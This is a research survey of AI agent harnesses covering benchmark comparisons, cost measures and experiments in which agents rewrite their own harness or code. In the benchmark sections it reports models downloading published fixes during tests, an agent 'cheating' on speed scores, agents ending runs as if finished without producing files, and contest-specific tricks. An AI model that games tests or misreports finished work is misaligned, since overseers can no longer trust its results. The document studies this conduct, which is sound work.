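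Some harnesses may score higher because they let the agent look up the answer. These benchmarks use bugs from public projects, so the real fixes are online. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the fix in 71% of attempts, and the researchers discarded those runs. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the code-hosting site GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Nobody has shown that this explains Claude Code's 9.5-point lead on the original SWE-bench Pro, but a comparison that gives agents open network access cannot rule it out.

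Limits on time and tokens can also bias a comparison. A tight limit most hurts the score of a harness that uses more time and tokens for planning and checking, while a generous limit hides that extra use. METR first limited Opus 4.5 to 8 million tokens per task in both harnesses. Its score in Claude Code still seemed to be rising near the limit, so METR repeated the Claude Code runs with 32 million tokens, and the estimate barely changed. The tasks in *PolyWorkBench* had a 30-minute limit, and there is no comparable check of how the harnesses would have ranked with more time.

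Finally, Anthropic and OpenAI designed Claude Code and Codex mainly for programmers who check on the work often, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a report offering to do more, although there was no user to accept. METR thinks that small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, could make both harnesses moderately better at its tasks. A harness that makes an agent's work easier to follow and correct can also raise output per worker without changing the agent's time horizon. METR's result therefore doesn't show how much these products help the people who use them.

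### Do stronger models gain less?

If harnesses mainly make up for models' weaknesses, they should add less as models improve. Hu and colleagues found some support for this on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. With DeepSeek's models, OpenCode, the more elaborate harness, made little difference to the weakest and the strongest but helped those in between. In *Self-Harness* (2026), harnesses automatically tuned to each model also added more for a weaker model (19 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0) than for a stronger one (11 points).

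The Qwen trend could be partly chance. On the 300 tasks that Hu and colleagues used, the lead shrank from about 18 tasks to 8. Liu and Han estimate that even a test with 445 tasks can reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more. Hu and colleagues also found the opposite pattern on ProgramBench and another benchmark of open-ended programming work, where only the stronger models did consistently better with the more elaborate harness.

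Starace had predicted that the most capable models would be the least sensitive to the harness. For Anthropic's three models, from weakest to strongest, the gaps between the best and worst harness were as follows, leaving out the runs that the provider's fault had ruined:

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
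| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The prediction held on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones. ReAct had different tools from the other harnesses, which may have contributed to the gaps. The pattern also may not generalize, because the models all came from one company. On the harder questions, GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, explain how the limits of a test can make the gap between the best and worst harness grow or shrink as models improve. They ran four small models, with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, in five harnesses on 18 tasks. If one harness scores close to zero with every model, the gap grows because only the best score can rise. If the best harness is already near a perfect score, the gap shrinks because the others catch up. Both effects appeared in their results, and they concluded that the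 experiment could not settle whether the gap grows or shrinks with model size.

With models this small, the choice of harness can determine whether a run produces any output. In 127 of 357 runs, the agent left none of the files the task required, and 85 of those runs ended normally, as if the work were done. The share of runs with no required files ranged from 6% in Mingbird, which Wang and Huang built for small models, to 69% in mini-SWE-agent. Wang and Huang also describe results from *Pairing Matters* (2026), which tested three lightweight models on 100 programming tasks in six harnesses. One model's success rate differed by up to 44 percentage points between harnesses.

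The answer also depends on how one measures the gain. Suppose a harness raises a weak model's success rate from 40% to 50% and a strong model's from 90% to 95%. The weak model gains twice as many points, but its failures fall by only a sixth, while the strong model's fall by half. For someone who has to step in after every failure, the harness saves a larger share of that work with the strong model.

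The results conflict, plausibly because a harness helps most on tasks near the edge of what the model can do. A model that is too weak cannot use the extra tools and plans, and one that already does the task well does not need them. If so, the gain on any fixed benchmark will fade as models improve, but a similar gain may appear on harder tasks.

### Dividing progress between model and harness

When a company releases a new model and a new harness together, the rise in the score combines both. To separate them, someone has to test all four combinations. Suppose the scores are:

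| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 50 |
| New model | 60 | 80 |

The total gain is 40 points. If the harness changes first, it adds 10 points (from 40 to 50), and the new model then adds 30. If the model changes first, it adds 20 points (from 40 to 60), and the new harness then adds 20. Neither order is more correct, so a common solution is to average each component's gain across the two orders, which credits the harness with 15 points and the model with 25.

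The order matters because the two improvements would add 10 and 20 points separately but add 40 together. The extra 10 points are the interaction, and averaging splits them equally, which is a convention. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which divides the variation among scores on medical tasks instead of a gain over time, adds the whole interaction to the harness's share.

The interaction between model and harness can also be negative. In leaderboard figures that Hu and colleagues collected for SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 66.4% in OpenHands, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 64.9% and 70.4%. Changing both the model and the harness raised the score by 17.6 points. The averaging method attributes 9.5 of those points to the harness and 8.1 to the model. Each change added less once the other was in place, perhaps because both helped with the same tasks.

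A mismatch between model and harness can distort this calculation as much as it distorts a simple comparison. If the old model could not handle the new harness's tool format, it might score 20 in that harness instead of 50. The new harness would then appear to subtract 20 points when it is changed first and add 20 when it is changed second. Those effects average to zero, so the calculation would attribute the whole 40-point gain to the model. Yet users of the new model would still lose 20 points if they went back to the old harness.

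The leaderboard example also compares two harnesses that were both available, so it measures the value of choosing the better harness, not progress in harness design. Measuring progress requires running a current model in an old version of the same harness, which Liu and Han did as a side check. On their 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5 in a year-old version of Claude Code came within one task of its usual result. They also cite work by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who ran a fixed model in 35 consecutive releases of one harness and found no significant gain in score, while token use nearly doubled.

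These two results suggest that recent updates to established harnesses contributed little to the rise in scores on this kind of programming benchmark. The evidence is weak because a test with 45 tasks can miss a gain of several points. The tasks are also much shorter than the projects Anthropic built its more elaborate harnesses for. Skills the model learned from earlier harnesses count toward the model's contribution in this calculation, so it may understate what harnesses contribute over several generations.

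## Experiments in which AI rewrites its own harness

Engineers usually improve a harness by reading records of failed runs, working out a cause, changing the code and rerunning the tests. A harness is ordinary software, so a coding agent can do this work too. Harnesses could then improve without engineers, and an agent with a better harness might write the next one faster. Experiments published between 2024 and 2026 found that automated search produces better harnesses for the tasks used in the search. The gains only sometimes carry over to new tasks, and there is little evidence that they speed up later improvements.

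### How the search works

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, define the goal as finding the harness H that gives a fixed model the highest expected score:

H* = arg max over H of E[r(τ, x)]

Here x is a task drawn at random from the relevant kind of work, τ is the record of the model's run on x inside H, and r is the run's score.

Nobody can calculate this maximum, so Meta-Harness looks for it by trial and error. It starts with a few existing harnesses, runs each one on practice tasks, and saves the code, the scores and the full traces (step-by-step records of the runs) in a folder. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, looks through the folder, forms a theory of what went wrong and writes one or more new harnesses. The system checks that each new harness runs, tests it on the practice tasks, saves the results in the same folder and begins the next round. A typical search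 tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

The coding agent produced better harnesses when it could read the traces. On text classification, its best harness scored 56.7% on the practice tasks when the agent had the traces, 41.3% when it had only the code and scores, and 38.7% when it had the code, scores and written summaries. Testing one harness can produce 10 million tokens of records, far more than a context window holds, so the agent searches the files as a programmer would. In the most demanding experiment, it opened a median of 82 files per round.

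According to the log of that experiment, which used Terminal-Bench 2.0, the first two candidates each combined a bug fix with new instructions to clean up files, and the score fell from 64.4% to 58.9% and 57.8%. Both candidates shared the instructions, so the agent suspected they had caused the drop and tried the fixes alone, which scored 63.3%. Three more changes also lowered the score. The seventh candidate, the best of the run, left the existing code alone and added a step that lists the installed languages, package managers and files in the first prompt, so that the model would not have to spend several turns finding them.

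With Opus 4.6, the final harness solved 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for the hand-built harness it started from. The difference is one or two tasks out of 89, and the search had used the same 89 tasks to improve the harness. The text classification result is stronger evidence, because the final test used new examples. The optimised harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed one, and added less than a quarter as much text to the prompt.

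Meta-Harness built on several earlier systems, including the one in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, August 2024). There, a "meta agent" programmed new agents in code, with all its earlier designs in its prompt. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested this approach on four sets of questions. The designed agents averaged 52.2%, compared with 49.0% for the best hand-designed agent, but they averaged 55.9% when the meta agent ignored its earlier designs. A long history helps Meta-Harness, possibly because its agent can choose which records to read, though it also used a much newer model.

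*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, May 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. It keeps an archive of working versions and builds on weaker ones as well as the best, in case they lead to better ones. After 80 rounds, its score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The first version had only a command line and a file editor, so some of this gain came from adding features that good harnesses already had.

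GEPA, which followed in July 2025, rewrites only the prompts. A model reads records of earlier runs, describes what went wrong and proposes new instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *GEPA* that it beat the leading prompt optimiser by 12% on a mathematics competition. In another comparison, it outscored reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, even though that training used 24,000 practice runs.

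### Compared with simply trying again

A search runs the agent hundreds of times, and those runs could instead go into repeated attempts at the tasks themselves. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. Every method started from a harness with only a command line, and each had five rounds. The scores are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini:

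| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, for comparison | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness revised for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A harness revised for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without test results, the model had to judge its own work. With test results, a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed. Revising one harness for all tasks was the worst use of five rounds in both columns, and without test results it did no better than a single attempt.

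This comparison leaves out that a harness found in one search can be reused on thousands of tasks, whereas retries multiply the compute needed for every future task. Wang and colleagues also tested such reuse by optimising a harness on 45 tasks, choosing the best version on 10 others and running it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after optimisation. A test of this size could have missed a gain of a few points, but it showed no sign of the improvements that earlier studies found when they tested on the same tasks they had used for the search.

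A harness may add little on Terminal-Bench, because a command line is enough for most of the tasks that models can solve. Results were better in games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar visual games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 out of 100 with a fixed harness, and 77.5 when it could rewrite its memory, skills and tools as it played. Rewriting the memory alone raised its score to 59.3, and the rest of the gain came from additions such as a tool that compares two frames of the game. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. On five simulation games from another benchmark, the average gains were only 4 to 6 points. In all these games, the agent adapted its harness to one game at a time, so the results are evidence of fast learning within a task but don't show that the harness would help on other tasks.

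*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) also fits a harness to one task, by comparing each version's output with the previous version's. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), two rounds of this process let Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort beat the same model at maximum effort, and inference costs fell by up to 60%.

A reusable harness also has to recover the cost of the search that produced it. El and colleagues compared the cost per correct answer of an AI-designed agent and a hand-designed one, including the cost of designing the former. On two of their four question sets, the AI-designed agent became cheaper after about 15,000 questions. On the other two it never did, because it cost more to run per question and its gain in accuracy was too small to make up for that.

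### More frequent successes or new ones

An optimised harness can raise a score through elicitation, which makes the agent succeed more often at tasks it could already sometimes solve, or through expansion, which lets it solve tasks it previously could not. Elicitation raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k almost unchanged when k is large, while expansion raises both. The difference matters for self-improvement because an agent that learns from its own successes can't learn from a task until it has solved it at least once.

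Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, used this to find out what Meta-Harness adds. They ran the search with Claude Opus 5 as the coding agent, then ran the original and optimised harnesses 64 or 128 times on each test task. They also ran the original harness with a stronger system, either a larger model from the same family or the same model with more reasoning. In LawBench, the model predicts criminal charges from a case description. In HotpotQA, it answers questions by finding and combining facts from different articles, and in AppWorld, it writes code to operate simulated apps.

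| Test | Attempts | Original harness | Optimised harness | Stronger system, original harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench | 1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| LawBench | 64 | 53.0% | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| HotpotQA, hard questions | 128 | 70.7% | 70.7–73.2% | 78.0% |
| AppWorld, hard tasks | 128 | 82.5% | 88.9–92.1% | 92.1% |

On LawBench, a model with 20 billion parameters and an optimised harness beat one with 120 billion parameters by 16 points on a single attempt. The lead disappeared by the 11th attempt, and after 64 attempts the smaller model was 4 points behind. Most of the smaller model's gain came from elicitation, meaning that it more reliably solved cases it could already solve some of the time. It had solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once with the original harness, and it solved 49 of those and seven new ones with the optimised harness. The 49 cases account for 21 of the 25 points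 by which its single-attempt score (pass@1) rose. The seven new cases were still a solid gain, because the model now solved them about two thirds of the time.

Optimising the harness barely raised an 8-billion-parameter model's coverage (pass@128) on the hard HotpotQA questions. The percentages suggest a subset of 41 questions, of which the model solved 29 with the original harness and 29 or 30 with the optimised ones, while the 32-billion-parameter model solved 32. The gap is only two or three questions, but in one search all 40 candidate harnesses stayed below the larger model on hard questions. When Kim and colleagues repeated the search with more hard questions among the practice tasks, pass@1 on hard questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model's 59.5%, but coverage stayed at 73.2%.

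Coverage expanded more on AppWorld, rising by 6 to 10 points on the hard tasks. The best optimised harness matched what the same model achieved with more reasoning.

Interactive tasks probably gain more because the agent's actions determine what it sees next. In LawBench, the prompt contains the facts of the case from the start, so the harness can only change the examples and instructions that accompany them. In HotpotQA, a better harness can find facts that the model would otherwise never see. One question depended on an article about the film producer George Litto. The original harness repeated the question as its second search query and never found the article in 128 attempts. The optimised harness based its second query on the first search's results, found the article in 125 of 128 attempts and gave the right answer in 122.

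Whether a gain counts as elicitation or expansion depends partly on the number of attempts. If an agent solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, it has only a 12% chance of solving it within 128. A harness that raises the success rate to one in 100 increases that chance to 72%, so the task would probably look newly solvable even though the agent could already solve it occasionally.

For most users, elicitation is the more valuable of the two. It raises the chance that a single answer to a LawBench question is correct from 19% to 44%.

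### Transfer to other models and new tasks

A harness optimised for one model can also improve the performance of others. Lee and colleagues optimised a harness for one small model. The harness looks up similar solved problems before the model attempts a mathematics problem. They then tested it on 200 olympiad-level problems with that model and four others. All five improved, by 4.7 points on average. An ordinary keyword search provided 3.4 of those points, so the optimisation added about 1.3.

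How much a model gains also depends on how well it can use the new harness. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu et al., 2026), models wrote new skills (reusable instructions) for an agent as it worked through SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-235B gained up to 19.3 points, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Opus had little left to gain, whereas Qwen3-32B often failed to load the skills and followed them less closely as a run went on.

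Transfer to new tasks is less reliable. On nine new text-classification datasets, the harness from Lee and colleagues averaged 73.1%, compared with 69.6% for showing the model 32 examples. But Kim and colleagues had worse results when they tried their optimised harness on three new datasets. Its pass@64 was 6 to 11 points lower than the original harness's on all three, and its pass@1 was slightly higher on only two.

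They traced one of these failures to a rule in the harness's code that chose the prompt by the number and length of the possible labels. The prompt for long lists of short labels allowed several answers, because a legal case can involve several charges. The harness used the same prompt for Banking77, a set of bank customers' messages that each have one correct label, and the model sometimes gave two. Lee and colleagues' harness also did worse on Banking77 (82.7%) than 32 plain examples did (86.0%).

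The best evidence of broad transfer comes from Weco AI, a company that makes research agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Weco's system, AIDE², rewrote a stripped-down agent that improves code through repeated experiments. Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and kept the seven that raised the agent's score. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778 with the same budget per task throughout. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further searches kept only two and four rewrites.

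The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the search, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the practice tasks. One reason may be that the practice tasks covered three kinds of work, which made narrow tricks less useful than on a single benchmark. Many of the changes were also general. For example, the original agent put its whole history into every prompt, while the final agent used short summaries that made typical prompts 7 to 50 times smaller. In a separate test, the share of cases in which the agent improved a program's measured speed without a matching benefit in real use fell from 55% to 32%, even though selecting agents by score could have encouraged this kind of cheating.

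### Does a better agent make better improvements?

For these gains to compound, an improved agent must also be better at improving agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming will be, since rewriting an agent is a programming task. It outperformed a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes, which supports this assumption. But the agent with the best score may not be the best one to build on. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform.

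In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well agents can improve agents. Each of their agents has one part that does tasks and another that rewrites the whole agent, including itself. The agents first evolved on two tasks, reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots. The researchers then moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The rewriting part had 50 rounds to produce a good grader and could not change itself during them. Accuracy rose from 0% to 63%, while the rewriting part from before evolution made no progress in the median run. Moving only the evolved rewriting part to the new task gave almost the same gain, 62 points. Among other things, it had learned to keep records of which changes worked.

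The starting score of 0% exaggerates the improvement, because the initial graders failed by giving answers in the wrong format. The advantage of earlier experience also shrank when the rewriting part could keep changing. After 200 rounds, agents that started from scratch reached 61% and agents with earlier experience reached 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. Experience on other tasks gave the agents a head start, but *Hyperagents* does not claim to show that improvement speeds itself up.

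In AIDE²'s eight-day search, the engineers' agent, not the agent being improved, wrote all the rewrites. The first two successful rewrites came within six steps, and the other five took another 79. In what Srikanth and colleagues call an ignition test, an improved agent from the middle of the search and the engineers' agent then each ran three 50-step searches from the same starting point. Their average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent came close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the engineers' agent, but three runs each are too few to settle whether it was faster. The test also left out the original stripped-down agent, so it can't show whether the rewrites had made the agent better at making improvements than it was at the start.

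Better models could also speed up the loop if they write better harnesses. Lin and colleagues found little sign of this when seven models wrote updates for the same three agents. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest gain on one benchmark, ahead of Opus 4.6. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) similarly reports that an 8-billion-parameter model, trained to edit its own harness, did about as well on text classification as Meta-Harness, which relies on a frontier model. However, the updates in Lin and colleagues' study were skills, prompts and stored notes, and rewriting a harness's code may take more ability. Lee and colleagues think their own method became practical only in early 2026, after coding agents had improved greatly.

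Even a much better improver would have to wait for test results. In AIDE², testing the candidates cost far more than writing them. A better improver could save time by needing fewer candidates, but each one would still have to work through the practice tasks, usually several times because the scores are noisy. If a worse candidate gets a lucky score, the search adopts it and builds later candidates on it.

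## Harness gains expressed as training compute and as money

A gain of 10 points on one benchmark can't be added to a gain of 10 points on another, because the tasks differ in difficulty and the scores can measure different things, such as the number of correct answers or how well a model predicts text. Even within one test, a point near the top of the scale removes a larger share of the remaining failures than a point lower down. Scores also don't measure what anyone would pay to have the tasks done. Researchers have therefore tried to convert such gains into training compute, the price of a given score, and the cost of the human work that would achieve the same improvement.

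### Training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance as much as a given technique does. If a model trained with compute C scores higher with the technique, and reaching that score without it would take an estimated training compute of C′, the gain is C′/C.

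Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute raises a score by 10 points. A harness that adds 7 points then gives the same gain as multiplying training compute by 10^(7/10), or about five.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They mostly searched published results for cases where a small model using a technique beat a larger model without it, which gives a lower bound on how much training compute the technique is worth. LATS was the only agent harness for which they gave a figure. It explores several possible next steps at each point, tests the code and reflects on failures. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 without it. GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train, so LATS was worth more than a tenfold increase in training compute. On a question-answering test, they estimated a 400-fold increase, but that relied on a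 trend drawn through two data points.

Most of the techniques in the survey, which also covered extra training on selected data, improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by more than five would, and some as much as multiplying it by more than 20. Epoch AI, a research institute that took part in the study, summarises the result as 5 to 20 times more compute at less than 1% of the cost. That figure covers the one-off cost of preparing the model. Running costs often stayed the same but sometimes rose about a hundredfold. LATS used about 80 times as much compute per problem because it called the model twice for each of five candidates at up to eight levels.

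Whether LATS is cheaper than training a larger model depends on how often people use the system. Under the usual rule for efficient training, a model with ten times the training compute is about three times as large and takes about three times as much compute to run. Solving a problem with LATS on the smaller model would then take about 25 times as much compute as asking the larger model once. That is a minor expense for someone testing what a model can do but a major one for a company that serves millions of requests.

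The conversion also depends heavily on the benchmark. If ten times the compute added only 1 point in the example above, the same 7-point harness would appear to be worth ten million times the compute. A very high figure can therefore mean that extra training barely helps on that test. Davidson and colleagues had this problem with Minerva, a model given extra training on scientific papers. They estimated that the gain equalled 5 times the training compute on school mathematics and 1,700 times on competition mathematics, and considered some of these estimates implausibly high. The figure has no meaning if the model can't do the task at all without a harness. That is the case for most work that agents do, so Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one harness with another instead.

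The gain also depends on the model. Asking a model to reason step by step produced a gain of about 9 times on several tests with Google's PaLM models, but only 1.2 to 2 times on seven of eight tests with another family of models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute, so any single multiplier holds at only one scale. For harnesses, the gain may shrink as models improve. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that on machine-learning tasks, a stronger model in a basic harness tended to close the gap with a weaker model in a specialised harness.

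Multiplying the gains from several techniques is also unreliable. Suppose two harness features each add 7 points alone but only 10 together, because they help with some of the same tasks. Each feature alone gives the same gain as about five times the compute, but the pair gives the same gain as ten times, not 25. Davidson and colleagues expected such overlap but had too little data to measure it. Eli and Joel, who extended the analysis for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, also concluded that forecasting these gains would require new experiments.

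Even a sound estimate overstates a harness's general value if the harness helps with only one kind of work, because five times the training compute usually improves a model at almost everything.

### The price of a given score

Comparing harnesses by price takes running costs into account and doesn't require estimating what a larger model would have scored. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes each agent's accuracy and the cost of its model calls. The leaderboard's first 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each, according to the paper *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

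The data covered 18 models on benchmarks in programming, web browsing and scientific work. Models typically ran both in HAL Generalist and in a harness made for the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues plotted cost against the log odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the raw score p. On this scale, a rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%.

On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, specialised harnesses in the strongest cases reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to two years of progress, assuming that better algorithms cut the price of a given score tenfold each year. However, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) had estimated that prices fell five- to tenfold a year in total, and that algorithms accounted for only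 about threefold. At the threefold rate, a hundredfold reduction would take just over four years.

Both comparisons make harnesses look more important to progress than the data can support. The hundredfold gap is between two harnesses available at the same time, and the data contain too little history to show how fast harnesses have improved. The baseline, HAL Generalist, worked very badly with some models, and the specialised harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

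Cost gaps between popular products can be much smaller than the 40-fold difference in token use that Vats and Golev found. imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* reports a test of Codex, Claude Code and Pi on 64 programming tasks, with two open-weight models on rented chips. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Codex solved 33 tasks for $22.80 ($0.69 per solved task) and Claude Code solved 32 for $45 ($1.41 per solved task). With Qwen3.8-27B, the two cost almost the same per solved task. A software update can also change costs suddenly. One update to Claude Code broke the reuse of earlier computation, and the share of the prompt that the server could reuse fell from 97% to 30% until a patched version restored it.

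Gundlach and colleagues also report that harnesses explain more of the variation in their data than models do. The benchmark and the logarithm of the cost together explained 52% of the variance in the log odds of success. Adding the identity of the harness improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

This finding is about value for money, so it is compatible with Shi and colleagues' finding that the model matters more for raw scores. Stronger models usually cost more, and the calculation attributes part of their advantage to price. Most of the harnesses ran on only one benchmark, so the calculation could also fit a separate harness effect to each benchmark, but it had to give each model the same effect on all of them. It therefore understates the importance of a model that is good at programming but poor at browsing.

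The effect of a better harness varies by benchmark and model, so the results don't give a standard discount for using one. On ScienceAgentBench, a specialised harness consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, it helped some models and hurt others, and two models had only about a 58% chance of ranking in the same order under both harnesses.

### METR's expenditure horizon

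In July 2026 METR proposed comparing money spent on an agent with money spent on people. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which spending on the agent and spending on people produce the same improvement. The agent produces more improvement than people at smaller budgets and less at larger ones. The measure assumes that agents make quick early gains and then run out of useful ideas sooner than people do. An agent that did better than people at every budget would have no expenditure horizon.

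METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. To estimate the cost of human progress, METR asked two leading contributors how long six of their improvements had taken. Their answers came to about 14 hours of work per 1% of speedup. A language model that read the contest's code changes estimated 10 hours, or about 16 after correcting for its underestimates on the six known cases. METR valued the work at $150 an hour and rounded the cost to $2,500 per 1%.

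Six models then worked alone from the 78th record, each with up to $10,000 for model calls and experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR retested them. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a speedup of about 4%.

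The horizon depends strongly on the assumed price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Some of the gains were also of little use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted the changes that produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rest included tricks tailored too closely to the contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the network just before training ended.

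METR's harness was probably wasteful. It gave each agent constant access to 32 GPUs, while the two contributors had mostly worked on one, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. But METR thinks a more efficient harness would not change the horizons dramatically. If an agent finds 1.3% of improvements and then stalls, its spending matches the human cost at $3,250 (1.3 × $2,500), whether it took $500 or $3,000 to find them. The horizon therefore mostly measures how much improvement an agent can find, and can fail to reflect a large fall in the cost of finding it.

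METR also describes a measure that would capture such a fall: the money saved by using the agent until hiring people becomes the cheaper way to get the next improvement. In this example, the saving is $2,750 if the agent's work costs $500 and $250 if it costs $3,000. A harness that cut the cost from $3,000 to $500 would raise the saving elevenfold but leave the horizon unchanged.

The measured horizons are small compared with the $250,000 that METR estimates for all human work on the contest, but they are already out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, and that stronger models have followed. The test also measured agents working alone, whereas researchers usually work with them.

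### Cost per accepted result

For ordinary work, the simplest measure is the cost per finished task. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) used it to test two common ways of spending more compute on a question, a majority vote among several answers and having the model revise its own answer. Neither usually raised accuracy enough to justify the cost. The measure excludes the cost of checking which answers are correct.

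A fuller formula, close to the one in UT Austin's *Optimize cost per accepted result*, a set of lecture slides, includes the people involved:

Cost per accepted result = (cost of all runs + human review + rework) ÷ number of accepted results

The total cost covers tokens, tools and computing for every run, including those that fail. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) found that failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones and lasted four times as long. GPT-5-nano had the lowest price per token in that study but needed the most calls and the most time. Agents with similar scores can also differ widely in cost. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), where agents write training tasks for other models, two agents scored 0.184 and 0.177, but one agent's usable tasks cost 2.3 times as much as the other's.

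Reducing one part of the formula can also increase another. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* warns against minimising the tokens in each tool call, because an agent that loses information it needs may have to repeat work. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) similarly says that cheaper runs can raise total spending if they leave people with more rework.

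Suppose a company runs one model in three harnesses and gives each harness the same 100 tasks. Reviewing each submitted result costs $10 in labor, and the company discards rejected results without reworking them.

| | Harness A | Harness B | Harness C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per run | $1 | $5 | $2 |
| Results submitted for review | 80 | 90 | 65 |
| Results accepted | 60 | 66 | 60 |
| Cost of all runs | $100 | $500 | $200 |
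| Cost of review | $800 | $900 | $650 |
| Cost per accepted result | $15.00 | $21.21 | $14.17 |

Harness B has the highest score but costs the most per accepted result. Harness C costs twice as much to run as A and completes the same number of tasks. It is still the cheapest overall because its checks hold back 15 bad results that a person would otherwise have to read. A benchmark that counts only solved tasks would rank A and C equally.

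If someone has to do the remaining tasks by hand, the choice of harness depends on whether each extra task it finishes costs less than paying a person to do it. Harness B finishes six more tasks than Harness A for an extra $500, or about $83 each. Despite its higher average cost, B is worth the money if a person would charge $200 for each of those tasks, but not if a person would charge $50.

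## Trials and field studies of programmers using agents

Researchers have measured how agents affect working programmers by timing tasks done with and without AI, and by comparing programmers' output before and after they adopt it. The results range from a 19% slowdown with early-2025 tools to a doubling of code changes at one company by April 2026. None of the studies changed the harness while keeping the model fixed, so each measures the combined effect of harness and model.

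### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. For each task, the developer predicted how long it would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

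Developers defined each task before the coin flip, so splitting a job into pieces or writing longer code could not make AI look more productive. METR measured the time they spent on each task, including changes that reviewers asked for:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

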